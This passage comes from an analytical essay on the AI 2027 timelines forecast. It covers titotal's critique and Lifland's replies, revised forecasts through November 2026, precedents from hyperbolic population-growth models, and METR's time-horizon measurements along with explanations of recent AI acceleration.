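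Lifland had already made some of the other changes in his May 2025 revision. That version allowed d to vary and let growth stay exponential for a while before becoming superexponential. According to titotal's reading of the code, about 90% of runs eventually became superexponential, up from roughly 40%. Titotal saw no reason for the delay. Lifland added it because he finds the case for easier doublings much stronger at long horizons.

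In his first reply, in June, Lifland doubted that the critique would significantly change the forecasters' overall median, but later added a note that it plausibly would. A shift of more than two years is large for a forecast whose original median was about two years away. Even after the shift, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 remained a serious possibility, which was the conclusion the forecasters most wanted to defend.

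### Should anyone act on a model like this?

titotal doesn't object to rough models as an intellectual exercise. The complaint is that AI 2027 presented a rough model as rigorous research and that people were basing life decisions on it. A physicist would normally want strong theoretical reasons for a model, or a successful test against data, before acting on its predictions, and titotal thought this one had neither. It used nine parameters for the simpler method and about five more for the other, when METR had measured only 11 AI models. titotal advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and to avoid any that would go badly wrong if their forecast did.

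Lifland answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Law school, for example, costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. Someone who enrols because predictions about AI are too speculative is in effect assuming that AI won't transform legal work soon. Even under "extreme uncertainty", the decision depends on how the probability is spread over time. Spreading it evenly over the next thousand years favours enrolling, while giving some weight to the short timelines common inside AI companies might not. He thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

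In the comments under titotal's critique, Ben West asked what better model people should use. Gregory Lewis suggested using a wide range of models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving AI 2027's very little weight. Another commenter argued that a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

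The two sides are closer on practical advice than the exchange suggests. Lifland agreed that people should mostly avoid actions that would backfire if advanced AI took a long time to arrive. But he thought planning for uncertainty still requires rough probabilities for the various outcomes, and he wanted to know what probability titotal gave to artificial general intelligence by 2030. titotal had declined to offer a rival forecast, arguing that it would only encourage overconfidence.

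How much the corrections should change someone's mind depends on why they believed the forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines supplement mainly explained the team's reasoning and did not generate the scenario's dates. Those dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, and moving everything by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The forecasters therefore had reasons for their view that the bugs did not affect. A reader persuaded by the supplement's graphs may not have had other reasons, and should have moved their estimate by about as much as the model's median moved.

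### The forecasts after the corrections

The group replaced the model in December 2025 and has moved its forecasts earlier at every update since. The forecasts concern different milestones. An Automated Coder is somewhat less demanding than the superhuman coder milestone used in 2025. A Superhuman AI Researcher is more demanding than either, because it must also match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments.

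| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The December figures are the ones AI Futures Project gave in April. The original December announcement had slightly later dates, 2030 for Kokotajlo and mid-2032 for Lifland.

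The December model kept the superexponential curve but predicted a much later superhuman coder than the old one. With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The old model had overestimated this speedup because it ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and the interpolation bug had added to the error. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did the need for computing power to run experiments. The remaining year came from revised estimates for the horizon trend and other inputs.

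The choice of curve still mattered a great deal. When Kokotajlo switched the new model to exponential growth and changed nothing else, the forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent trend, the forecast was 2030 even with exponential growth.

In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier, largely because new models kept to the faster trend seen since 2024. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

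By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. This was partly because the argument over how superexponential time horizons are was unresolved, and partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. In their simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, much like the corrected research multiplier. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

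Current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. But the forecast date depends only moderately on current uplift. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027 and 1.2 gives spring 2029. Time horizons, revenue and the full uplift model also gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgment and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting his uplift estimates.

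The November forecast goes much further. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's new estimate that AI is speeding up overall progress by an amount that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance three months earlier. Besides forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

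The return to 2027 does not show that the 2025 curve was right, because the new date is still only a forecast and comes from a different method. Its simple extrapolations use AI's skill at choosing research directions, its effect on researchers' productivity and the share of research tasks it has automated, and none extrapolates time horizons. Most give dates between July and December 2027, and one gives mid-2028. The group also kept only the runs of its existing model that matched the new estimate of acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027. Faster research can bring the dates forward without the 10% rule. Lifland and colleagues examined their model's inputs and structure to find out why its predictions had been so far off, but reached no firm conclusion.

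## How have curves of this kind fared against data?

The best-known hyperbolic forecast reached its end date on 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published it in *Science* in 1960, under the title *Doomsday*. They fitted a curve to two dozen estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

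Here t is the year, and population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87. Each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so d is roughly 0.5.

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that a population's growth rate rises with its size, because people communicate and cooperate, which lets a larger population get more out of its environment. In most population models of the time, growth slowed as people competed for resources.

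About 8.3 billion people were alive when the end date passed. Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, mainly because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated. Prosperity therefore stopped producing the additional people that the feedback required.

The slowdown in growth took much longer to show up in the population count. The formula gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion. Growth after the war had been so fast that population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s. For some thirty years after growth began to slow, anyone checking only the number of people would have thought the forecast was too low.

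### Population, technology and world output

The economist Michael Kremer gave the feedback a firmer basis in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everybody can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. He also assumed that better technology, by feeding more people, raises population until income per person is back at subsistence. Together these make the growth rate of population p proportional to p itself:

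(1/p) · dp/dt = k · p, which gives p = 1/(k(t₀ − t))

Kremer found that population growth had roughly followed the d = 0.5 hyperbola for most of history. He also used a test that did not depend on the curve's shape. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another. By 1500 the Old World, the largest of them, had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. In Kremer's model, families have fewer children once incomes are high enough, which ends the hyperbolic growth.

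In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a similar curve to world output over the past 12,000 years, adding random shocks so that the model produced a range of futures. Its median date for infinite output was 2047. But output since about 1970 had grown more slowly than the model predicted. Roodman took the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model left something out, such as limits on natural resources.

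Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits much the same history without a hyperbola. It models world output as three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times faster than the one before. The series has no end date. It allows for another jump, to an economy that doubles in days or weeks, but any estimate of the jump's timing is a guess from very few examples.

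These precedents are only indirect evidence about the AI 2027 curve. Population followed a hyperbola because of a feedback, whereas the 10% rule is supposed to hold before AI helps with research. Population growth is more like AI speeding up AI research, where the feedback could also fail if one step stops responding. The failure of *Doomsday*'s prediction doesn't show that a time horizon can't become infinite, because an infinite horizon, as Lifland defines it, doesn't require an infinite amount of anything physical.

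Population data also depart from an exponential curve far more than time horizons do. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before (d = 0.5), the doubling time falls to a sixteenth of its original length after four doublings. If each takes 90% as long (d = 0.9), it falls by only about a third, which is hard to detect in noisy data.

### Too few points to choose a curve

titotal showed how easy it is with METR's original 11 models. He fitted them with two superexponential curves, each with three parameters, and over the range of the data the two look alike. By about 2030, one is infinite and the other has reached a horizon of a few months. A good fit to those points therefore says almost nothing about which curve to extrapolate.

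METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve to the growth of time horizons. The first part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously. METR still relies on its March 2025 comparison to justify choosing an exponential over a hyperbola on its website.

### METR's measurements since March 2025

The first year of new data looked superexponential in that the doubling time shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put METR's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The last two periods are centred about two doublings apart, so taken literally these figures imply d² = 135/185, or a d of about 0.85, with each doubling taking about 85% as long as the one before. But each rate depends on a handful of models, and Greenblatt thought progress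 in 2025 was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

The 80% horizon, which AI 2027 used, rose more slowly. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August. Another user replied that this was strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential, because its graph showed four hours by the end of the year, but that was the mistaken graph. The 10% rule gives about 80 minutes for the end of 2025, and an exponential with the same first doubling gives 70. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, two of the best models of late 2025, at only about half an hour. Both curves were too high, so the miss is evidence against the assumed starting pace but little evidence about the curve's shape.

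In January 2026, METR replaced its test suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. The table shows 95% intervals. The first figure on the new tasks still uses old results for models from before 2023.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
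| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the acceleration came from changing the tasks, which made the trend line steeper for the same models. On the new suite, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%.

The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount raises or lowers the trend line without bending it. The analysis could not test for an error that grows with task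 length, which might arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

Human time may also be an uneven scale for measuring task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AIs hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the 2 to 30 minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the start of 2025, so some of the speed-up in those years may come from the scale. The scale can't explain fast growth after that, when 50% horizons were already above 30 minutes.

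By early 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for METR's test to measure precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it judged the model roughly on trend. The measurements therefore became less precise just as the exponential and superexponential curves were starting to separate.

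METR published a larger update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

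A working week is close to what AI 2027's curve would give. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of one hour, the 10% rule with a first doubling of 4.5 months reaches 48 hours after 20 months, in October 2026. An exponential that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 47 hours by then, so the match doesn't favor either curve. By February 2028, the first curve would be at 20 working years and the second at half a working year.

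For the update, METR also tested models on work that a program can't grade. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

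Data from inside the companies show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on employees' real tasks with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and those in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long. A constant gap would not change the shape of the curve, and Lifland had allowed for messier work by requiring a ten-year horizon. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either projection, which would make METR's trend a poor guide to how fast horizons on real work are growing.

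### Measuring AI against human reliability

People fail more often on long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, therefore defines the horizon as the longest task at which an AI is still as reliable as METR's human testers. METR fitted the testers with the same kind of logistic curve as it used for AIs. Write the log-odds of success on a task of length t as a − b·log₂ t for the AI and a_h − b_h·log₂ t for people. The two curves cross where

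log₂ t = (a − a_h)/(b − b_h)

For GPT-5, this happens at about four and a half hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. If the AI's success rate declines as gradually as people's does, b equals b_h and the horizon is infinite. METR's usual 50% horizon becomes infinite only if the success rate stops declining.

On this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The post compared exponential and hyperbolic fits using Akaike weights, which score each curve on how well it fits, with a penalty for extra parameters, and sum to 1 across the curves.

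| Horizon | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Human-relative horizon | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first row is practically a tie. In the second, the hyperbola has a weight of 0.99, but this is weak support because a couple of data points could change it. The analysis left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the post warns that the weights are quite sensitive to which models it includes. There were decent reasons to leave those two out, since METR couldn't run GPT-2 with the same software as later models and had to use a substitute for GPT-3.

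An addendum on Opus 4.5 shows how fragile the measure can be. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes, while Opus 4.5's was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for people. The horizon calculation divides by the difference between the model's figure and people's, which was close to zero for Opus 4.5. METR thinks its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of the fitted 22%, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's under the same assumption.

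Before the addendum, the post predicted that AI would overtake METR's testers at every task length by 2 September 2026. Opus 4.5 had nearly done so in November 2025, nine months early, if the testers are a fair standard and their curve can be extended far beyond any task they attempted. The predicted date becomes 28 December 2026 with the stronger human baseline, and 16 April 2027 if people could do 80% of 16-hour tasks. Neither date has arrived yet.

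### Three explanations of the speed-up

Time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, even allowing for measurement problems. The simplest explanation is a single step from one exponential to a faster one. Around that time, companies began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test in which models can't use external tools, but it had too little early data to rule out a change.

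METR's latest figures are also consistent with a single step in the growth rate. Its doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days in January 2026 and 3.6 months (about 110 days) in November. Under the 10% rule, three more doublings should have shortened the doubling time by about 27%. The two figures come from different task suites, so they don't establish that growth has slowed, but they give no sign that doublings are still getting shorter.

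The second explanation is AI 2027's assumption that growth is superexponential in effective compute. The most relevant evidence is that Opus 4.5's success rate declines more gently as tasks get longer, as Lifland's argument about long-horizon skills would predict. But the trend in that slope is very noisy. The LessWrong post's author said in the comments that the trend across all companies became statistically significant only when Opus 4.5 was added. Extrapolating the slope for OpenAI's models gave a date of around 2029 for matching METR's testers, much later than the hyperbolic fit did.

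The third explanation is that AI is speeding up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has not seen it.

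The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analysis choices gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed when it began in late 2025.

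Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with only public models, even this series can be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading much harder to maintain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted the data quite well.

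If overall AI progress had doubled in speed, researchers' labour would have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that growth in compute contributes part of AI progress, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour has sped up, it must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

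Research acceleration can't explain the original bend in METR's chart, because the faster growth of 2024 and most of 2025 falls within the period METR used as its baseline. It is, though, the best-supported explanation for what has happened at Anthropic since. If the capabilities index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, as AI Futures Project thinks, then doubling the index's pace would halve the doubling time of horizons even with d equal to 1. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such halving, but it covers leading models from several companies, and the index's pace across all developers had increased by a factor of only 1.4.

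This is also the explanation that most resembles Kremer's account of population, with AI systems taking the place of extra inventors. Population stopped following a hyperbola when one link in the feedback failed. The feedback in AI research could fail too if computing power for experiments ran short, or if ideas became harder to find faster than AI could add labour. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.
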